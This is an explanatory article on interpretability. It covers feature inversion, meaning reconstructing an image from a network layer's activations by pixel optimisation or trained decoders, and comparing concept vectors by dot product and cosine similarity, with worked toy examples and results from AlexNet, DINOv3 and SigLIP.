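# Reconstructing a network's input from its activations, and comparing concepts by dot-product similarity

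## What does it mean to invert a layer or to compare two concepts inside it?

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. Each number in the new list comes from its own unit, or neuron, which multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that a layer outputs for one input are its activations.

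In a plain chain of layers, later layers can only use information about the photograph that passes through these numbers, so researchers want to know what the numbers encode. One approach is feature inversion, which means recovering an input, exactly or approximately, from a layer's activations to see which inputs fit them. The other is to take the activations for two concepts, such as dogs and wolves, and use a dot product to check whether they point the same way.

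### Activations in image and language networks

Convolutional image networks run the same neurons on every patch of the picture. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) explains that each neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, runs hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch. One layer therefore produces a grid of vectors, one per patch, and each vector may be 512 numbers long. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes this output as a cube. Two of its axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, which is the detector that produced the number. A grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 channels would hold about 100,000 activations for a single photograph.

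A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes one vector per token, called the hidden state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) write the hidden states of one layer as a table with a row for each token. They study decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, in which a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. If "the cat sat" is three tokens, the hidden state at "cat" depends on "the" and "cat" but not on "sat".

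These numbers have no labels. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls them "unitless numbers", and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise describes the activations of current language models as long lists of numbers that people cannot easily decode. Knowing what each neuron responds to may not be enough to interpret a large value, because one neuron can respond to several different things. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, so a high value there could mean any of them. Such neurons are widespread, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field.

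A toy example in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows how a neuron can come to have several meanings. Two neurons have to store three colours. Red gets the activations (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2). A reading of −1/2 from the first neuron fits green and blue equally well, so both activations are needed to tell them apart. Researchers call this arrangement, with more features than neurons, superposition. A neuron can also have several meanings without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a rotation is enough. If a layer of two neurons stores one property along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), each neuron responds to both properties, even though there are as many neurons as properties. In both cases the meaning lies in the whole vector, which is what feature inversion and dot products use.

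### A layer small enough to invert by hand

A simple example is a layer with one unit that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂). This is the sum of the inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The input (1, 2) gives 3.

Going backwards from an activation means finding its preimages, the inputs that produce it. The preimages of 3 are all the pairs that add up to 3, such as (1, 2), (1.5, 1.5) and (10, −7), and on a graph they form a straight line. The preimages of 0 are all the pairs whose sum is zero or less, such as (0, 0) and (−4, 1), and they fill half the plane.

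An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the activations the same, or nearly so. Here, adding an amount to x₁ and subtracting it from x₂ never changes the output. When the output is 0, the sum can also change without affecting the output, as long as it stays at or below zero. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. This unit is not injective because (1, 2) and (10, −7) both give 3, so you can't tell from the output alone which one was the input.

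The input changes that a layer's weights cancel out form the null space of the weights. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that works backwards from a chosen output, one layer at a time, and uses the null space at each step to generate all the inputs that produce that output. The algorithm assumes that the function applied after each sum is invertible. The max function in the toy unit isn't invertible, because it maps every negative sum to zero.

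More units narrow the set of possible inputs, but how far depends on the input. If a second unit outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the layer's activations are (3, 1), then x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ − x₂ = 1, so the input must have been (2, 1). If the activations are (3, 0), the second unit shows only that x₁ is no larger than x₂, so half of the original line remains possible, including (1, 2) and (0, 3).

Restricting the inputs can also make a function injective. Suppose the only possible inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The first unit sends them to 0, 1 and 3, so it is injective on this list. Similarly, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that parts of a transformer are non-injective if they can receive arbitrary numbers, but it counts language models as invertible on the inputs that matter, which are actual texts. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in standard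 decoder-only transformers, different texts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token.

An image classifier should give the same label to a dog in sun and a dog in shade, and a layer that is invariant to lighting has discarded information about it. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) therefore studies the whole set of images that share the same activations, called preimages. Any one reconstruction is a sample from that set. Much of the set does not look like photographs, so most methods choose among the preimages using an image prior, which is an assumption about what natural images look like.

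In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used inversion to study why an object detector had confidently marked a patch of sea water as a car. The detector used HOG features, a hand-designed summary of the directions of edges in a patch. When they inverted the features of the sea water, the resulting picture looked like a car. They concluded that the features caused the error, and that a better learning algorithm or more training data would probably not remove errors of this kind. Their method builds pictures from patterns learned on natural images, so the car's finer detail need not come from the features, but the sea water and the car-like picture still had nearly the same HOG features.

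### Comparing two concepts

Comparing two concepts requires a vector for each. This is usually the mean activation on examples of the concept minus a baseline mean, which removes what the examples share with inputs in general. Suppose a layer of two neurons outputs (4, 5) on average for pictures of dogs, (5, 4) for wolves, and (1, 1) for a broad mix of pictures. The concept vector is then (3, 4) for dogs and (4, 3) for wolves.

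The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

(3, 4) · (4, 3) = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24.

On its own, 24 is hard to interpret, because the dot product grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement. Double the dog vector to (6, 8) and the dot product doubles to 48, although the direction is the same as before. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing by both lengths:

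cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Both vectors here have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the dog vector doesn't change the cosine. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

The three colours stored in two neurons show why dot products suit activations that nobody can read entry by entry. Every pair of colours has a dot product of −1/2 (for green and blue, 1/4 − 3/4), and since each vector has length one, the cosines are also −1/2. In the first neuron alone, green and blue look alike and red looks different, but the full vectors are at equal angles to one another. Rotating all three together would change every entry but not the dot products, so it makes no difference whether a concept has its own neuron or is spread over hundreds.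 However, a cosine of 0.96 between dogs and wolves doesn't show what the two have in common, which might be fur or grass in the background.

### Two methods that resemble inversion

Feature inversion is easy to confuse with two other techniques that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied to a large image classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Feature Visualization* notes that different authors have used the term "feature visualization" for quite different methods.

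The first technique synthesises an image that excites one neuron as strongly as possible. Simonyan and colleagues, who credit the idea to Erhan and colleagues in 2009, picked a class such as "goose", started from a blank image, and adjusted the pixels to raise the score for that class, with a penalty on large pixel values. Without a penalty, the toy unit has no best input, since larger inputs always give a larger output. With a penalty of 0.1 times (x₁² + x₂²), the best input is (5, 5), and the output is 10. This calculation uses no actual input, so the result describes the unit in general, whereas inversion starts from the activations that a particular input produced and tries to match all of them. Mahendran and Vedaldi distinguish the two techniques by their objectives, since inversion minimises the distance to the target activations and the first technique maximises a dot product, which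 keeps rising as the chosen activation grows.

Inversion and dot-product comparison sometimes overlap. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* makes pictures from averaged activation vectors and calls this feature inversion, but it maximises a dot product multiplied by a power of the cosine. The resulting pictures reflect the target vector's direction but mostly not its length.

The second technique is attribution, which marks the parts of an input that influenced an output. Its best-known product is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. For the toy unit at (1, 2), both derivatives are 1, so both inputs are equally influential. The derivatives are also both 1 at (3, 0) and (10, −7), so the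 map is identical for all these preimages of 3 and can't show which one was the input. Attribution requires the original image and shows how it affects the output, whereas inversion uses only the activations.

### Where inversion came from

The method is almost as old as back-propagation, the standard procedure for training networks, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce an error in the output. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, kept the weights fixed and used the same calculation to change the input. His network had learned the sounds of seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was, won), and he ran it backwards to spell words from their sounds. The "a" in "car" and the "o" in "con" have the same sound in his data, so the vowel sound alone had two preimages, and only the next consonant could determine the letter. Once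 the network received that consonant, it favoured the correct vowel in every trial. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method independently and found that the result depends on where the search starts. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, observed that a given output generally has infinitely many preimages, and proposed ways to find particular ones, such as the preimage nearest to a chosen input.

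Computer vision researchers inverted hand-designed image descriptors before they inverted deep networks. In 2011 Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez, in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*, rebuilt photographs from SIFT descriptors, which summarise each region of an image in 128 numbers and record no colour. They searched a database of other photographs for patches with similar descriptors and stitched those patches together. Famous buildings were easy to recognise in the results, and they warned that sending descriptors to an image search service gives away much of the picture. Vondrick and colleagues inverted HOG features in 2013. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted deep networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). From 1,000 numbers taken near the end of an image classifier, they reconstructed five visibly different pictures that were practically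 equivalent to the classifier.

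## How is an image reconstructed by adjusting pixels until the activations match?

To invert a layer, Mahendran and Vedaldi left the weights alone, as Williams had done, and adjusted the pixels of a picture until it produced the activations they wanted. The search starts from random noise and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current picture through the network up to the chosen layer.
2. Measure the feature error, which is the distance between the picture's activations and the target activations.
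3. Use back-propagation to work out how a small change to each pixel would change that error.
4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the error.

The method uses the original photograph only to compute the target activations. Everything in the reconstructed image comes from those activations, the network's weights, the random starting image, or the assumptions built into the objective.

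Suppose the target output for the toy unit max(0, x₁ + x₂) is 3 and the search starts at (1, 0). The output is 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4, and the derivative of the error is −4 for each input. Moving against the derivative with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.4 to each input. The new point (1.4, 0.4) gives an output of 1.8 and an error of 1.44, and further steps lead towards (2, 1), where the error is zero. A search from (0, 2) leads towards (0.5, 2.5), which also gives an output of 3. A search from (−1, −1) never moves, because small changes to the inputs leave the output at zero, so both derivatives are zero.

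A deep network chains many such units, so the search may not find the lowest possible error. Mahendran and Vedaldi still thought it reasonable to try, because the same kind of descent works for training networks, which is arguably harder.

### The objective and its penalties

The quantity that the search lowers is the feature error plus two penalties, which together serve as the image prior:

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + a N(x) + b V(x)

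Here x is the picture minus the average training image, Φ is the network up to the chosen layer, and Φ₀ is the vector of target activations. The constant σ scales x to the usual range of photographs, which matters mainly for the first few layers. The numbers a and b set the strength of the penalties.

Dividing the feature error by ‖Φ₀‖² puts it on a similar scale for every layer. Otherwise it would outweigh the penalties in layers with large activations and have too little weight against them in layers with small ones. Near the solution, the divided error should lie between 0 and 1 for every layer.

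N(x) is the norm penalty, the sum of the pixel values after each is raised to the sixth power. It keeps pixel values from going far outside the range of a real image. The high exponent makes the penalty almost flat for ordinary values and very steep beyond them, since doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64. In their 2016 extension, Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that some networks normalise their activations, so changing the intensity of the whole image doesn't affect the output. For those networks, the feature error can't determine the range of the pixel values, so the penalty has to.

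V(x) is the total-variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

V(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

The total-variation penalty discourages speckle, because it is very high for a picture in which every pixel differs from its neighbours. The standard version has β = 1, but with that setting Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated bright and dark "spikes". If a row of pixels has to rise from 0 to 4, the penalty at β = 1 is 4 whether the rise is a single jump or four steps of 1. In two dimensions, the penalty is then lowest when the change is squeezed into a tiny spot with a short boundary. With β = 2, the penalty is 16 for the single jump and still 4 for the four small steps. That setting removed the spikes but left the edges washed out.

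The updates used momentum, adding 90% of the previous step to each new one, and the search took a few hundred iterations. The 2016 version added jitter, a random shift of the image by a few pixels before each pass. Early layers sample the image coarsely, so shifting it spreads the corrections over the pixels in between, which generally makes the result crisper.

### Results on HOG and on a deep network

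Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested the method on HOG, the edge features that Vondrick and colleagues had already inverted. Back-propagation needs derivatives, so they rebuilt HOG as a small convolutional network that produces the same output. They then inverted the descriptors of 100 ImageNet photographs. They divided the feature error by the average distance between the descriptors of two different photographs in the set, so 100% would mean that the reconstruction was no closer to its target than an unrelated photograph. Their average error was 28%, against 66% for the earlier method. Their method took 60 seconds per image, while the earlier one took 2 to 3 seconds on the same processor. Vondrick and colleagues had also tried direct optimisation and found no advantage in it, so Mahendran and Vedaldi credit their result to the choice of penalty and to having exact derivatives.

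The main experiment used a close copy of AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. It has twenty layers if each operation counts separately, and they inverted every one of them for 100 photographs that the network had not seen in training. They repeated this with three strengths of the total-variation penalty. Average feature errors for five of the layers were:

| Layer | b = 0.5 | b = 5 | b = 50 |
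|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolutional layer | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| Second fully connected layer | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Last layer (1,000 class scores) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

They chose the weakest penalty for the first six layers, the middle one for the next six and the strongest for the rest, partly by looking at the pictures. With these penalties, the error exceeded 20% at only four of the twenty layers, and it was 8.5% at the last layer. The deep network was not considerably harder to invert than HOG, contrary to what they had expected.

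Reconstructions from the first few layers are nearly copies of the photograph, and those from the later convolutional layers are fuzzier but still look like the same photograph. In the fully connected layers, every neuron receives input from the whole image, and the reconstructions become collages of parts that are similar but not identical to the original's. For example, a flamingo comes back as several flamingos or pieces of flamingo, at different positions and sizes. Even reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores preserve some recognisable elements, and an abstract pattern keeps its distinctive visual features despite belonging to none of the classes.

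Reconstructing an image from different random starts shows which details a layer's activations don't determine. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi made four reconstructions of each of several images from VGG-VD-16, a deeper classifier. The legs of a spoonbill, a wading bird, shifted slightly between reconstructions. An abstract painting kept its texture, but the corners, edges and colours of its patches changed position. In a reconstruction from a fully connected layer, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph. Some reconstructions from deep layers also had large green areas, which Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute to the networks because the penalties treat all colours alike.

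Some of the increasing blur probably comes from the total-variation penalty rather than the layer's depth, because the penalty blurs edges by design and was a hundred times stronger for the last layers than for the first. Smoothing doesn't explain the duplicated flamingos, so they are better evidence that the late layers record which parts are present more reliably than where they are.

The same method can invert part of a layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept only the central 5 by 5 block of positions in each layer's grid. The penalties flatten any region that doesn't affect this block, so the remaining detail marks the area the block depends on. In some layers, this area was clearly smaller than the region that could in principle affect the block.

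They also reconstructed images from each of AlexNet's two groups of channels, which stay separate for the first several layers. Reconstructions from one group contained soft areas of colour, and those from the other contained sharp edges in light and dark. This division of work arose during training and was not designed.

### Why a low feature error does not make a faithful picture

At the last layer, the pictures with the lowest error in the table look the worst. Weakening the penalty from 50 to 0.5 lowered the feature error from 8.5% to 5.3%, so the activations matched the photograph's more closely, but Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that the pictures then bore "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

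Much of this comes from the number of values in each layer. A colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values, and the last layer has 1,000. You can therefore change any picture's pixels slightly in at least 153,587 independent directions and, to a first approximation, leave all 1,000 outputs the same. The feature error doesn't favour a photograph over these alternatives. Training doesn't either, because the network has learned only from photographs and its behaviour on other images is more or less accidental. By contrast, the first convolutional layer outputs 290,400 values, more than the picture contains, and a low feature error there does go with a faithful picture.

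The search also tends to stop close to where it started. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) by starting from a photograph instead of noise. They adjusted it until its activations at the layer before the output of a ResNet-50 classifier nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. The result still looked almost exactly like the first photograph. In an ordinary network, images that produce the target activations exist very near any starting picture, so a search from noise can end on an image that still looks like noise.

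Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked people to identify such pictures. The researchers made them by adjusting noise to match the activations of natural images at several stages of ten vision networks, without the kind of image prior described above. Participants sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They did little better than chance on pictures matched at the latest stages, although the networks still classified these correctly. The activations matched well, with correlations close to 1, so poor optimisation does not explain the result.

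Adding a prior doesn't necessarily recover the original image. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, ran 2,000 steps of pixel optimisation on a smaller classifier, ResNet18, with jitter and a total-variation penalty. Across 16 images, the average cosine between the reconstruction's activations and the target was 0.958. The average pixel cosine was 0.035 between the reconstruction and the original, and 0.101 between reconstructions from different starts. Pixel cosine is a harsh measure, since an accurate reconstruction of a bird can score badly if it is shifted to the left, but values this low mean that the activations left most of the pixels undetermined.

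Shu's own method reached a pixel cosine of 0.939 on the same images, but it uses derivatives obtained by running the original image through the network. When Shu combined the activations of one image with the derivatives from another, the ResNet18 reconstruction resembled the image that supplied the derivatives (0.939), not the one that supplied the activations (0.034). The method's high score is therefore weak evidence of what the activations alone contain.

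Mahendran and Vedaldi measure error in the activations because they are looking for invariances, so they don't count a mismatch with the original image as a failure. The activations still have to match closely, since an error of 10% or 20% might hide differences that affect the network's output. In 2016 they therefore checked whether AlexNet gave the reconstruction the same label as the photograph. With a suitable penalty for each layer, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases.

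The prior is there to help people interpret the reconstruction. In the same paper, 13 people compared pairs of reconstructions made with no penalty, a weak one or a strong one, and chose the picture whose content was easier to understand. Some penalty was always better than none, and for very deep layers people clearly favoured the strong one. But some of the smoothness now comes from the prior, and nobody can tell from the picture alone how much of it the activations required.

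Another way to close the gap is to change the network. Engstrom and colleagues repeated their experiment on networks with adversarial training, in which each training image is altered by the small pixel change that most harms the network's answer. Such a network has to ignore many tiny changes that would mislead an ordinary one. Matching the second photograph's activations now produced a picture that resembled that photograph, even without a penalty. This also worked when the search started from noise, and for classes outside the training data. The search could no longer match the target while staying close to the starting picture. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports the same contrast for CLIP, a model that gives images and captions comparable vectors. Inverting ordinary CLIP image encoders gave uninterpretable pictures, which the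 paper attributes to the similarity between inversion and an adversarial attack. Adversarial training helps only if the aim is to study a network trained that way, since its pictures don't show what an ordinary network encodes.

### An untrained network as the image prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, kept the network under study as it was and replaced the total-variation penalty. They used a second convolutional network, a generator, that turns a fixed block of random numbers z into a picture. The generator has had no training and its weights θ start out random. The loop is the same as before, except that back-propagation carries on through the picture into the generator and changes its weights instead of the pixels:

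minimise ‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖² over θ.

Ulyanov and colleagues' default generator has two million weights and can produce almost any picture, including noise, but it fits natural-looking pictures faster. They fitted it to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, a version with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the two recognisable photographs than for the other two. Stopping the search early therefore tends to give a natural-looking picture. In one restoration example, the generator had recovered most of a compressed image without its blocky artefacts after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps it had reproduced the artefacts too. A likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so different patches of its output tend to resemble each other, as they do in photographs.

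For AlexNet, the untrained generator produced much clearer pictures than the total-variation penalty. The gain was greatest at the first two fully connected layers, where the penalty still gave noisy images and the generator's pictures were often interpretable. Ulyanov and colleagues also preferred these pictures to the output of a trained decoder, which can carry over biases from its training images. An untrained generator can't add objects learned from training images, but it still favours some kinds of texture over others. The comparison was also by eye, so it shows that the pictures are more legible, not that they are closer to the original.

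In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) applied the technique to VGG19 and two newer vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, to study recovery from activations with added noise. They chose it to reduce fine-grained artefacts without using a pretrained image generator. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) achieves a similar effect, also without a generator. It represents the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 and adjusts them all at once to match CLIP vectors. Brightening the whole sky then takes a few changes at a coarse resolution instead of thousands of pixel changes, and the optimisation no longer favours high-frequency noise.

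### Pixel optimisation on DINOv3

*Playing with Vision Embeddings* applies these ideas to DINOv3 ViT-S, the smallest model it names, which summarises an image in 384 numbers. The model was trained on images, without language, to produce similar vectors for different crops and altered copies of the same image. The search adjusts the pixels to maximise the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the target vector.

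At each step it also crops and alters the picture at random, as in the model's training, so that the match has to hold for many versions of the picture. This makes it harder to lower the error with fine noise that only works at one exact position. A total-variation penalty and an untrained transformer, which generates the picture as in the deep image prior, reduce the noise further. The post shows three reconstructions of an alpine landscape, made with raw pixels, raw pixels plus the random alterations, and the transformer plus the alterations. The last one clearly contains mountains, snow and a lake.

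Four separate runs for each of three photographs gave different pictures. Compared with the originals, the colours were too saturated, the contrast was too high, and some objects were duplicated or in the wrong place. The post attributes much of this to the method of generating the pictures. That is plausible for the colours, but the misplaced objects could also result from the model's training. Training a model to give different crops of a scene similar vectors does little to make it record exactly where things are. Reconstructions from AlexNet also contained extra flamingos, even though they used a quite different prior. We can't tell from the pictures alone which explanation is right.

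All these methods need the network's weights and a new search for every image. Shu's 2,000 steps took about 24 seconds per image, and the deep image prior took several minutes on a graphics processor. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, note that research on inversion has largely moved from interpretability to privacy, where the question is whether someone who intercepts a device's activations can recover the image. An attacker may not have the weights, but a decoder trained on pairs of images and activations doesn't need them or a new search for each image.

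## How does a trained decoder reconstruct the input, and why are its pictures blurred?

A decoder is a second network that takes a layer's activations and outputs a picture. To train one, researchers run a large set of photographs through the network they want to study and record the layer's activations for each one. They keep that network's weights fixed throughout. The decoder starts with random weights and outputs a picture for each set of activations. Back-propagation then adjusts the decoder's weights to lower the input error, which is the distance between its picture and the original photograph. After training on enough photographs, the decoder can also reconstruct ones that were not in the training set.

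In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs. The decoder for the last layer starts from the 1,000 class scores. Three fully connected layers turn these scores into a 4 by 4 grid, and five more layers each double the grid's width and height, producing a 128 by 128 pixel colour picture. One pass took about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

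A decoder also doesn't need derivatives of the network under study. Dosovitskiy and Brox could therefore use one to invert local binary patterns, a hand-designed descriptor that records which neighbours of each pixel are brighter than the pixel itself. The descriptor has no usable derivatives, so pixel optimisation doesn't work on it.

### Why squared error produces an average

Suppose that two photographs produce exactly the same activations and are equally common. They differ in one pixel, which is black (0) in the first and white (1) in the second. The decoder receives the same input in both cases, so it has to output the same value c for that pixel. Its average squared error there is

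½(0 − c)² + ½(1 − c)².

Black or white gives an error of 0.5, because each is right half the time and completely wrong the other half. Mid-grey (c = 0.5) gives 0.25, the lowest possible error. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards grey, although neither photograph has a grey pixel there.

The same holds for any number of images and pixels. Let x be an image drawn at random from those that produce the activations Φ₀, and let m be the average of those images, weighted by how common each one is. For any output c,

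E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²,

where E stands for the average over the images. The cross term drops out because differences from an average add up to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the decoder, and the second is zero only when c = m. The best possible decoder therefore outputs m, which statisticians call the conditional mean and Dosovitskiy and Brox call the "expected pre-image". The first term is the error that remains even then, and it measures how much the preimages differ from one another.

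Averaging blurs an edge when the activations don't determine its exact position. For example, a row of five pixels might have a sharp edge, with black on the left and white on the right. If the activations fit all four possible positions of the edge equally well, the average is a smooth ramp of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. The wider the range of possible positions, the blurrier the picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a measure of the layer's invariance. In pixel optimisation, by contrast, some of the blur comes from the total-variation penalty.

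The blurring comes from the squared error, so it can also occur when a model predicts something other than pictures. In *VFMF*, Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025) found it in models that predict the activations of future video frames. A single frame of their simulated scenes shows where the objects are but not how fast they are moving, so many futures fit it. A model trained with squared error predicts a smoothed average of those futures. A model that generates separate possible futures did better, and its advantage was largest when it had the fewest earlier frames.

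The weights in the average act as an image prior, which the decoder learns from its training photographs. If the uncertain pixel is white in nine cases out of ten, the best output is 0.9, which looks nearly certain even though the activations don't distinguish the two cases. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this when they computed HOG and two other descriptors from greyscale photographs and trained the decoders to output colour. The descriptors contained no colour, but the decoders often produced the right colours for sky, sea, grass and trees. They left some people grey, which is roughly the average of many clothing colours, and sometimes produced a wrong colour. So blur in a region shows that the preimages differ there, but the detail in a sharp, correct region may come from the prior.

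The average of several preimages may not be a preimage itself. Suppose a layer outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. The preimages of 2 are 2 and −2, but their average is 0, for which the layer outputs 0. A decoder's picture can likewise have a large feature error, so you can't assume that the network would respond to it as it did to the photograph. The decoder's picture shows what the matching images have in common, whereas pixel optimisation searches for one image that matches.

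### What the decoders recovered from AlexNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox divided the input error by the average distance between two test photographs. On HOG, their decoder's error was 0.24, compared with 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method and 0.61 for Vondrick and colleagues' method. They say this is expected because only their decoder was trained to minimise this error directly.

Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers look very similar to the photographs, but they lose more fine detail as the layers get deeper. The error roughly doubles from the last convolutional layer to the first fully connected one. Reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores still show the colours and the rough positions of large objects.

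Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the same layers were sharper but had the wrong colours and positions, and in one a single flamingo appeared as several. The decoders show that the late layers still contain at least rough information about position. Pixel optimisation probably misses it because moving an object changes the late activations only slightly, and the search stops with a feature error large enough to hide the change. A decoder can use such small differences if they correlate with position across the training photographs.

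Some of the recovered colour could come from the prior, as it did with HOG. To study colour in the last layer, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green or blue. The decoder recovered the new colours from the class scores. Blue apples are rare, so the typical colour of apples can't explain the result.

They then split the class scores. In one version they kept the five largest and set the other 995 to zero, and in another they set the five largest to zero and kept the rest. The reconstruction depended much more on the small scores than on the top five, which is less surprising given that 995 numbers can hold far more information than five. The decoder was not trained on vectors with entries removed, so the test measures its response to unusual input as well as the information in each part. Still, the small scores evidently contain details of the photograph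 that the top five do not.

The exact values of the activations in the first fully connected layer have little effect on the reconstruction. Each of the layer's 4,096 activations is either zero or positive. Dosovitskiy and Brox set all the positive ones to a single value, chosen to keep the vector's length the same, so that only the pattern of active and inactive units remained, and the reconstructions barely changed. Setting a random half of the activations to zero did more damage. When they combined the two changes, removing the half with the smallest values did little harm, but removing a random half did a lot. They suggest that the values may still indicate how important each unit is.

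Blending the activations of two photographs also has different effects at different depths. At the last convolutional layer, the decoder's output is an overlay of the two, like a double exposure. At the first fully connected layer, the blends give intermediate shapes, so one image morphs smoothly into the other. Blending at the convolutional layer mixes whatever the two photographs have at each position in the layer's grid. The fully connected layer has no such grid, so a blend there can correspond to a single object with an in-between shape.

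These blends are not activations of any real photograph, however, so the prior affects their reconstructions too. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested how strong the prior is by drawing each activation at random from its usual range, independently of the others. Random vectors for the fully connected layers gave somewhat realistic pictures, while those for the last convolutional layer gave pictures closer to abstract art.

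### Separating the layer's size from its training

AlexNet's late layers are much smaller than the input picture. The last convolutional stage outputs 9,216 numbers after pooling, and the first fully connected layer outputs 4,096. The blur could arise because these layers are too small to keep all the picture's detail, or because training rewards only correct labels.

To separate the two, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders. An autoencoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but its training adjusts both to reconstruct the input. Theirs had the same design and layer sizes as AlexNet plus a decoder, so only the training goal differed. The autoencoders' remaining error reflects the limits of the design, and the gap in error between the two systems estimates how much image information AlexNet loses because of its training goal.

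The autoencoder's reconstructions were much better than AlexNet's in the higher layers. It reconstructed the image almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, so 9,216 numbers are nearly enough to encode the image, and most of the information AlexNet has lost by that layer is lost because it was trained to predict labels. The autoencoder's reconstructions from the fully connected layers were also blurred, though much less than AlexNet's, which shows that the size of these layers causes some of the blur.

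The autoencoders also had a fairly high error at the first layer, where one would expect the least loss. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute this to AlexNet's first step, which samples the image every four pixels and then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. When they removed the coarse sampling, the error fell a lot. The best reconstructions came from the fourth convolutional layer, probably because a decoder for a deeper layer has more layers itself and can learn a better prior.

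The pattern of active units also depended on training. This on-off code appeared only in the network trained to classify, which was trained with dropout, a method that switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The autoencoders' reconstructions were very sensitive to replacing the exact activation values.

### SigLIP and SigLIP2

Researchers have since trained decoders for transformers, including a Detection Transformer, which finds and labels objects in a picture. Reconstructions from its intermediate layers indicated that the model preserves shapes in context and is robust to changes in colour.

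Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, also studied the effect of the training goal by comparing two existing encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Both have the same architecture and turn an image into vectors that other models can use. SigLIP is trained only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2's training adds three tasks: writing captions, filling in hidden parts of an image, and self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the output of another version of itself. SigLIP was trained on the English part of a web collection and SigLIP2 on a multilingual part, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training goal.

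For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, both encoders output a 14 by 14 grid of vectors with 768 numbers each. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the photograph has colour values, so the size of the layer doesn't force any loss. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained a decoder for each encoder on 115,000 photographs to minimise squared pixel error. Before decoding, they scaled every vector to length one, which removes extreme values but also discards whatever the lengths encoded.

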